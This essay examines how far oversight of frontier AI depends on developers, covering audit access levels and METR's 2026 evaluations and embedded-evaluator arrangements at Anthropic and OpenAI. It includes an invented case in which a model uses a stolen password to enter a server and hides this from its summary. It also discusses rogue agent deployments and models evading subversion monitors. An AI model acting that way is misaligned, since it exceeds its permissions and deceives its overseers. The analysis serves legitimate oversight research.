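# Can regulated AI developers be essential implementers of their own oversight?

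## Which parts of oversight depend on the developer

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Overseeing them means finding out from outside whether a model is dangerous and making sure that somebody removes the danger. Regulators, public testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and third-party evaluators (private organisations that test models or examine a company's safety practices) each do part of this work. It is difficult for all of them because the developer holds the models and the records, employs the people who understand them, and is often the only party that can fix a fault.

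Regulators of food, mines and aircraft have relied on the companies they regulate for decades, and much of the theory about this reliance comes from those industries. The degree of reliance matters. A developer is an *essential implementer* of a control if the control cannot work in the time available without the developer's cooperation, because nobody else can do its part. Much cooperation is not essential in this sense, because it saves money or time but the regulator can manage some other way without it.

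### The substitution test

A developer's help with oversight is essential when no one else could do the job in time if the developer refused. Whether it is essential varies across the work of oversight, so it helps to consider six tasks separately: detecting a problem, preserving the records of it, disclosing it, giving outsiders access, explaining what the evidence means, and acting on the findings.

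Suppose a developer has trained a new model that nobody outside the company knows about, and a few hundred of its engineers use the model to write and run code. This is called internal deployment, and it often comes before any public release. An engineer asks the model to speed up a slow data job. The model finds a colleague's password in a shared file, uses it to enter a server it has no permission to enter, finishes the job and leaves the intrusion out of its summary. The company's systems log every command but delete the logs after thirty days.

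**Detecting.** Users, researchers and journalists can report problems with a public model, but not with an internal one. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. So nobody else can detect problems in the developer's place, and the developer may miss them too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which concedes that it is speculating for lack of outside information, expects companies to discover faults in their internal systems mostly after something has failed. The dependence has limits, though, because if the server had belonged to another firm, that firm's security staff might have caught the intrusion themselves.

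**Preserving records.** This part of oversight depends most on the developer. Once the logs are deleted after thirty days, neither expertise nor legal authority can recover them. A regulator can order a company to keep its files, but only after learning that there is something to keep. The developer also decided, long before that night, what its systems would record. The drug industry offers a bad precedent. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book on how governments regulate business, reports Braithwaite's finding that drug companies kept two kinds of records: one for internal use that identified who was to blame, and one for outsiders that obscured it.

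**Disclosing** an incident does not strictly require the company, because any engineer who saw the logs could tell a regulator or a newspaper. But an authority cannot count on this, because it takes an employee who knows what happened, understands that it matters and is willing to risk their career.

Only the developer can give inspectors access to the model, because it controls the machines the model sits on. A legislature can penalize refusal, but it still needs the developer to provide the access. Compulsion probably works better for access than for disclosure, because inspectors know when they have been refused access but may not notice when a developer stays silent about an event that nobody suspects.

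**Explaining.** Outside engineers could read the command logs and would probably reconstruct most of what happened that night. They would be slower to judge whether the shared password file was a known hazard, or which alerts the security team normally ignored. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, for example, that training a model further takes carefully chosen settings, which developers often find only after weeks or months of testing. An auditor without those settings has to start from scratch. That is a nuisance for an inquiry a year later, but it may make the developer essential while the model is still running inside the company. Having the developer's staff in the room does not guarantee a full explanation, however. Ayres and Braithwaite quote an American drug executive whose officers had instructions, when government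 inspectors visited, to "only answer the questions asked, not to provide any extra information".

A court could order the company to switch the model off, and if the company rents its computers, their owner could perhaps do it. Blunt measures like this therefore don't depend entirely on the developer. But no one else can change the model so that it stops taking passwords, because that requires the developer's training systems and the people who run them.

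Failures early in this sequence also undermine the later steps. If the company never noticed an intrusion and the logs have expired, even an inspector with full legal access will have nothing to inspect.

### What each kind of access can establish

Outsiders who are given access can get very different amounts of it. Black-box access lets them only send the model queries and read its answers. In the invented case, testers could build a mock office network, leave passwords in it and count how often the model picks one up. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this level of access as the minimum for any informative audit, partly because the results faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only for the queries testers thought to send. Casper and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee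 anything about the remaining ones, so black-box tests can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. A developer that knows the tests in advance can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

With white-box access, an outside auditor can examine a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input), and can train it further. Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit with sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the user's views. An auditor who can only query the model must look for pandering in its answers. One with white-box access can also check whether a classifier can tell, from the activations alone, that the user has said they are conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model has little information about the user's politics to tailor its answers to, which is stronger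 evidence against sycophancy than a set of answers that show no pandering. Further training can restore harmful abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove. These methods had limits when Casper and colleagues wrote, and they called the thorough analysis of large models an open challenge. Many intermediate arrangements, known as grey-box access, let the auditor see some internal values but not others.

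An outsider with full white-box access could not learn from the model what happened on the night of the intrusion. The weights do not record who saw the alert, whether the safety team had objected to using the model, or what managers decided the next morning. Casper and colleagues use a separate term, outside-the-box access, for access to code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. In their scheme, even complete access to the model permits none of the checks that rely on those materials.

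Oversight depends on the developer for employee-level access, which means access to tools, documents and colleagues comparable to a staff member's. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists nearly this level of access, including governance records, the allocation of computing power and staff interviews alongside model internals. In the invented case, this is the access that would settle whether the company had followed its own rules. It is valuable partly because outsiders can request a document only if they know it exists, whereas someone who can talk to the engineers can ask what documents there are.

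Access on this scale could leak trade secrets and the model weights. Casper and colleagues think this risk is manageable because auditors can run their analyses through an interface that does not let them copy the weights, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. They add that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaks, since rivals regularly try to hire them.

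### Evaluations, audits and incident reports

People use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but the two activities depend on the developer in different ways. An evaluation measures some property of a model or a company, such as how readily a new model takes passwords that it finds. The evaluator mainly needs access. An audit checks conduct or claims against a stated standard and ends in a formal opinion. The standard might be the company's safety framework, a published document that says which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. The auditor would check whether the company ran the promised tests before it deployed the model on its own servers, which requires records and explanations as well as access to the model.

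An incident report notifies an authority that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Unless information leaks, the report has to start with the developer. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report near misses as well as concrete harms, and the password episode would presumably count as a near miss. The paper contrasts this proposal with the AI Incident Database of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. The database then held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harms from deployed systems, so it would have excluded the password episode.

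An auditor's opinion is less reliable the more the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, so for now even a clean opinion depends partly on the developer's honesty.

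How much oversight depends on the developer also varies with its legal basis. Some arrangements are voluntary, like several developers' promises to give the UK government early or priority access to their models, and a developer can let a promise lapse. Others rest on contracts, which are binding but whose terms the developer has negotiated. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Under a statute, the legislature sets the terms. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explain in *Management-Based Regulation* that American meat inspectors may review a plant's safety plan and all the records behind it, and take their own samples, whether or not the plant's owner agrees. The inspectors still have to be able to understand the plan and records.

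### Who should do the checking

Three positions on this have serious defenders. Much of the disagreement is about which is worse, the outsider's lack of knowledge or the company's lack of motive.

Those who worry most about regulators' limited knowledge want regulation to govern how a company manages itself. Ayres and Braithwaite call their version enforced self-regulation. Each company writes rules for its own circumstances, and a government agency approves them or sends them back as too weak, with public interest groups invited to comment. The company then pays for an internal inspection group. Government inspectors mostly check that this group is independent and tough, though they keep some capacity to inspect directly. Breaking the company's own rules becomes an offence. If managers overrule the internal inspectors, the compliance director must report it to the agency, and failing to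 do so is a crime. In the invented case, if the internal group had recommended suspending the model and executives had kept it running, the compliance director would have had to tell the regulator.

The argument for relying so heavily on insiders is that they do the work better. At one Australian drug plant where Braithwaite did fieldwork, a team of three from the American parent company inspected twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time, while the government sent one person for one day a year. Company inspectors could also do things that officials legally could not, such as slipping understrength samples into a laboratory's queue to see whether the staff would report them. In the securities trade, an industry association inspected 45 per cent of its members in 1968, while the federal regulator inspected only 5.5 per cent of the remaining dealers the following year. These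 figures count inspections rather than violations found, and the drug example covers only one plant. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that companies may be more capable of regulating themselves, but "they are not necessarily more willing to regulate effectively". They also knew of no place that had tried the complete scheme, though some had tried one half of it or the other.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that a regulator can prescribe a technology if companies are much alike and their methods are stable, and can prescribe a result if it can measure the result. Where neither holds, it can require companies to plan, which means identifying their own hazards, choosing controls and monitoring them, as food processors do at each stage of production where contamination could enter. Frontier AI looks like a fair candidate (this extends their argument, which predates the industry), because its methods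 change quickly and nobody can measure the risk of a rare disaster as they would measure smoke from a chimney. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies have no motive of their own to pay for public benefits or to reveal what they know, and that unless the regulator supplies one, companies probably won't carry out costly plans. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals required companies to draw up plans for using less of them, but not to follow those plans.

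Others see the developer's motives as the whole problem, and count a check only if the checker is independent of the company. Brundage and colleagues reject letting developers go on "grading their own homework", a practice with a poor history in other industries. Self-assessment can go wrong even when developers act in good faith, because a developer judges whether its system is too risky to release while also racing for market position, and its safety teams come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. Critics of self-assessment therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait out a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, which is some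 evidence that outsiders help.

The internal audit function, which companies have long used, falls between these two camps. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) recommends a team inside the company that reports to the board of directors instead of to senior managers, and that employees can approach with concerns. He accepts that senior managers can capture the team, which supporters of independent oversight consider reason enough not to rely on it alone. However, even an auditor who judges independently can depend on the company for all the evidence.

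The third position is that public bodies should build the capacity to test for themselves. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, from aviation to company accounts. Governments did more of the auditing where potential harm to third parties was high, the risks were uncertain, claims were costly to verify and the information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues argue that advanced AI fits this description closely enough that public bodies should take a direct part in testing models for critical risks, especially where the tests need access to the models' internals. Private auditors could handle most governance and security audits under public supervision. The public bodies would need a large staff, possibly hundreds of people in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union. Brundage and colleagues instead prefer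 a market of private auditors because they do not want to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise and agility.

Stein and colleagues describe who audits in these industries but do not measure whether the audits work, so the pattern may reflect habit as much as good judgment. Their proposal also gives developers a role, since public bodies would need extensive access to models and facilities, and AI companies might help collect evidence in every kind of audit. In their case study of cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, where government involvement is among the heaviest, the operators' own staff still collect some of the evidence.

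## What voluntary access produced in METR's 2026 reports

Private evaluators depend on developers even more than public bodies do, because no law entitles them to access models or documents. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, works entirely by agreement with the companies it studies. In 2026, four developers let it test their internal models for a report on the whole industry. One of them, Anthropic, later let METR measure how fast the company's research was speeding up. Both times METR got more access than outside evaluators had been given before, so the two reports are a fair test of how much access a willing developer will allow.

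### Four companies and one public report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is about the AI agents that developers run inside their own companies. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks with software tools. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text in which the model reasons before it answers or acts. That text can give some idea of why the model did something. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR used this, its own tests and published work to write a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report or remove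 its conclusions, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to correct details or add information.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them very robust.

METR described the arrangement's weaknesses in a footnote to its summary. Any company could have left silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged that the missing material was very important to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were left out without any note. METR stood by its conclusions but wrote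 that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

### The pace of research at Anthropic

The second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on 5 November 2026. It assesses whether AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. If it is, dangerous abilities could arrive before the safeguards against them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's own list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, past gains in the efficiency of training methods, headcount,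 staff surveys, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive, and some topics were off limits in the interviews.

Anthropic also supplied staff, and METR worked most closely with two researchers whom it believed to be the company's best informed on this question. They met METR's staff often, gathered data and did some of the analysis. No outsider could have replaced them within eleven weeks. Their involvement also meant that Anthropic employees helped produce the figures about their own company.

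The main figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable methods, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. METR's overall estimate was about twice the earlier pace, though it said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown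 calls*, mention disagreements within METR's team and its warning that the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and not to messier work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80 per cent. Some of the evidence for this is weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves, on average, about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR called such self-reports hard to interpret. If employees really do twelve times as much work and the company's models improve only twice as fast, most of the extra work is not going into better models. It is at least as likely that the employees overestimate their productivity.

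METR gave Anthropic a full report of about a hundred pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended on the missing material. It also printed a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR reported that it had found no sign of a serious bottleneck to progress over the following twelve months, and added that its view on this had changed several times during the work. This finding matters a great deal for forecasting, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, as Mowshowitz notes.

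### McCandlish's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy as its responsible scaling officer, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said Anthropic did not disclose exactly what was driving the speed-up because the information is commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He conceded that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work, but said Anthropic had probably got the trade-off right and would keep reviewing it.

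The roadmap argument is serious. If the missing pages explain which methods make research faster, publishing them would probably speed up research elsewhere. But Anthropic had both commercial and safety reasons to remove these pages, so outsiders cannot tell which led to the removal. Anthropic made the decision alone, while planning to sell shares to the public later that month.

McCandlish's reasons also apply only to public disclosure, and are not reasons to stop a second evaluator or a committee of Congress from reading the whole report in confidence. Mowshowitz, who would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might well get Congress the hundred pages, but it would be much less likely to get it two researchers willing to spend weeks explaining the data behind them.

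The objection that McCandlish conceded is more serious than it sounds. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put the pieces together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see, as well as its honesty. METR said that the public must rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

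Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, had made the general argument six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and argues that safety standards cannot develop from judgments that outsiders cannot inspect. People who never see a company's ledgers can still give some weight to an accountant's opinion, because accountants apply known rules and other accountants know what following them involves, but METR had no such rules to apply.

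In October, Anthropic had explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety and would instead give evaluators deep access and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". In November, the public got the conclusions but little of the evidence.

### When Anthropic wrote the case itself

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports worked the other way round. Anthropic argued that a particular risk was low, and METR looked for flaws in the argument.

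In 2025 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would contribute to a later catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes of its own accord. METR read the unredacted argument and Anthropic's internal critique of it for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and questioned the company in writing and in interviews. One draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the complaints in the meantime. METR agreed that the risk was low. At Anthropic's request, it also commented publicly on the redactions, which were small, and found them justified. On METR's advice, Anthropic added some information about a redacted passage that mattered to the argument.

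Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised the survey. The most reassuring answer available was a chance below 50 per cent, so the answer of an employee who thought the chance was 40 per cent would have counted as reassuring. Five people first gave more worrying answers, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify. One of the five never gave a direct answer afterwards, although the company had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR judged the evidence inadequate but still accepted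 Anthropic's conclusion, because of its own tests and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of such automation.

Anyone can check a criticism like the one about the 50 per cent option, because doing so requires only the wording of the question and no access to Anthropic. Readers of the November report cannot check most of the evidence that persuaded METR, and in this respect the older format served the public better.

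Its drawback is that the reviewer has to start from the developer's question. METR complained that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of research, and not the chance that AI might speed research up dramatically well before then. It recommended tracking how measures such as the efficiency of training methods changed over time. The November report used such measures to examine this possibility. METR could now choose its own question, but it could publish much less of what it found.

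I would expect that pattern to recur, though a handful of cases cannot prove it.

In the spring, Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review and to redact parts of it. It did neither, but METR's access was much narrower then. In a Reuters story published by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, an unnamed person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings with evaluators said that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. An evaluator with deeper access will therefore see more of what the company most wants to keep secret.

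### Staying welcome

METR depends on developers for access, which donors cannot provide, rather than for money. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models, and METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company periodically and combine the results into industry-wide reports. Those reports will be incomplete if a company declines to take part a second time.

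In a footnote to the Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships had influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and had given it a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful evaluator might drop such claims anyway, but one with no such relationships to protect might have spent another week checking whether they were true. Readers can't tell how many claims METR dropped.

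None of this requires a threat, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them and could choose somebody else next time. The companies also depend on their evaluators to some extent. Few organisations can do this work, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly named METR as a suitable evaluator, so dropping it after a harsh report would have looked bad. A new evaluator would have less of this protection than a well-known one.

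### Disclosing alone

A developer that opens its records also puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. The November report covered only Anthropic. Chan and Huamani set its findings beside Amodei's call two months earlier for the industry to slow down, which made the company look inconsistent. No report of this kind showed whether OpenAI or Google had sped up just as much. Rivals also learned whatever the public learned about the pace of AI research, without having to disclose anything in return. Coglianese and Lazer's warning that companies have no motive of their own to reveal what they know applies more strongly when only one company is revealing it.

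The Frontier Risk Report reduced the disadvantage of disclosing alone by covering four companies at once, letting them anonymise facts and avoiding obvious comparisons between them. That probably made it easier to join, but it also kept customers and regulators from knowing which company had the weakest safeguards and pressing it to improve. Legally requiring every frontier developer to admit an evaluator would address the disadvantage more directly, because every developer would then be disclosing.

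### Did METR publish anything unwelcome?

Defenders of voluntary access can reply that METR publicly criticised the companies that gave it access, and that the companies allowed it to. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed. It also told the public that agents inside four leading companies might plausibly escape the companies' control on a small scale. These findings refute the cynical view that an invited evaluator only ever praises the companies that invite it.

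The finding about speed supports the reply less strongly because, although it was alarming, Anthropic may not have minded it very much. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and Amodei had been arguing in public that AI was helping to build its successors. Investors may well like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast.

METR published a less favorable finding the same day. It judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated overall how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had written in that report that the speedup was considerable but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible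 that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

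This is good evidence that METR was willing to embarrass a company it hoped to work with again, but weaker evidence about voluntary access in general, because the public never learns about a review that a company vetoes or a pilot that it quietly leaves. In all three reviews of Anthropic's reports described here, METR also agreed with the company that the risk was low. METR may have been right, but this means that none of the reviews tested whether Anthropic would let it publish a finding that called for withdrawing a model. METR could compare the two versions of the August report only because Anthropic chose to share the private one.

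## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An evaluator that visits a developer to write a single report mostly sees what the developer has collected for it. Embedded evaluators instead work inside the company, with access to its internal systems. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, and by mid-November both companies had signed agreements with some evaluators, on very different terms.

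### The promises of September 2026

Amodei made the first promise on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, the essay called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess whether its models behaved as their developers intended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same.

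Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement also signed by Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic describes the Accord as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a post in which OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description mentions employee-level access, so a company could probably comply with the Accord through a much more modest programme than Altman had promised. OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its programme on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noticed that the announcement left out Altman's pledge and feared that the company was retreating from it.

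Both companies had reasons to invite evaluators in and reasons to limit what they could publish. According to the Reuters story that CNA carried, AI companies were presenting outside evaluators as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down, which is attractive to a company facing demands for stricter rules. OpenAI was under particular pressure. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California sued OpenAI in the week of its announcement. But an evaluator with real access might reveal trade secrets or publish something that a plaintiff could use. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had since become more open in its negotiations. On 14 October METR proposed terms that included private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure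 of any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day.

### The terms

Six METR employees now work at Anthropic. Reuters describes their terms, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch story, adds some details. OpenAI made separate agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz quotes the terms that OpenAI and Apollo published, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in detail. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports some further restrictions from Apollo's announcement.

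| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scope | METR, within a broad remit covering Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | OpenAI agrees a specific task with each assessor; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| Systems open to evaluators | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams use them, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Apollo: selected models (some unreleased), training data, test results and monitoring systems. Transluce: a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
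| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI selects the staff to whom Apollo may speak |
| Funding | METR pays its own way | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies equipment and desks |
| Redaction right | Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential material; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
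| Right to say what was withheld | METR can describe redactions and dispute them in public | Apollo and Transluce can say how redactions affected their conclusions; Transluce will also list the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it |

The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI are most alike on evaluators' right to say what is missing from a report. This right is useful because readers who know a report is incomplete can give its conclusions less weight. The terms differ most on who sets the questions and who may talk to whom.

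### Anthropic's three levels of access

METR's team has company laptops and office space. So far it is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate one narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review.

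Levels like these let a company try out an unfamiliar evaluator before trusting it with more. They also give the newcomer a reason to be agreeable, because the company it is reviewing decides whether it moves up. Even METR, which was already well known, admitted that its wish for good relationships had influenced an earlier report. SecureBio can still be blocked from publishing at all.

Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. UA.News gives the same three as examples of what Anthropic can redact. The difference matters because METR can reason from material it has read but cannot publish, but not from material it has never seen. Architecture, meaning a model's internal design, could easily matter to safety. Suppose a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Monitoring software that reads the written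 reasoning would then catch less, and an evaluator who could not look at the design would have to discover this from the model's behaviour.

It is also unclear how narrow the redactions will be in practice. The heavily redacted November report may have been governed by older terms, since METR must have started work on it before the October announcement. But the new agreement would prevent similar redactions only if its redaction categories excluded research methods and computing power, and Anthropic's October post lists compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information.

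Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. But a bank that dislikes its inspectors' report cannot end their stay or choose a different supervisor, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to have them.

### Accenture, evaluator and business partner

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic announced on 18 September that Faculty would test its models and their safeguards, including by red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least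 $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. By October, Anthropic was describing all its evaluator partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with narrower access and publication rights.

Anthropic pays for Accenture's work. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic justified this by saying that it was important and urgent to start, and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Their minimum conditions were that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, that the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and that no payment should depend on its findings.

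Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. Anthropic (2025) had announced nine months earlier that the two companies were forming a joint business group, that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models, and that Accenture would have a practice dedicated to Claude. This is a more serious conflict than the fee. Even if Anthropic paid Faculty the same amount whatever it found, a report that Claude was dangerous would make Claude harder for the rest of Accenture to sell. In its October post, Anthropic says that evaluators need to be independent and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture could hold no equity in Anthropic and still lose money if Anthropic's customers left.

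Accenture knows how large businesses use AI in practice, which a research nonprofit may not, and it has the money to hire at a scale that METR would struggle to match. It also intends to work with other AI companies, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic's goodwill. These advantages don't remove the conflict, so Accenture would be a poor choice for deciding whether Anthropic had acted responsibly. But they may make it useful for testing particular safeguards, where another team can repeat the tests and compare the results.

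Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Sacks's objection is partly about sympathy, which is harder to rule out than payment because people who work on AI safety tend to know each other wherever they work.

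### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI divided its first phase into specialised assessments instead of giving one team a broad assignment. It says assessors get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with researchers, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

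Apollo has the most ambitious task. Six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
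4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If OpenAI's monitors have flagged no attempts at subversion, that is reassuring only to the extent that they would have flagged one. The first stage of Apollo's access includes the monitoring systems, the behaviour they flagged, and tools and computing power for its own experiments. Apollo can therefore, in principle, plant examples of subversion and see how many the monitors catch, but it would also need to search activity that no monitor flagged. It plans to publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal use and detection, each listing questions that Apollo could not assess.

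METR's main task is to look for that kind of missed failure in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. METR can sample the recorded attempts and monitoring records and run experiments on checkpoints. It chooses its own priorities within that run.

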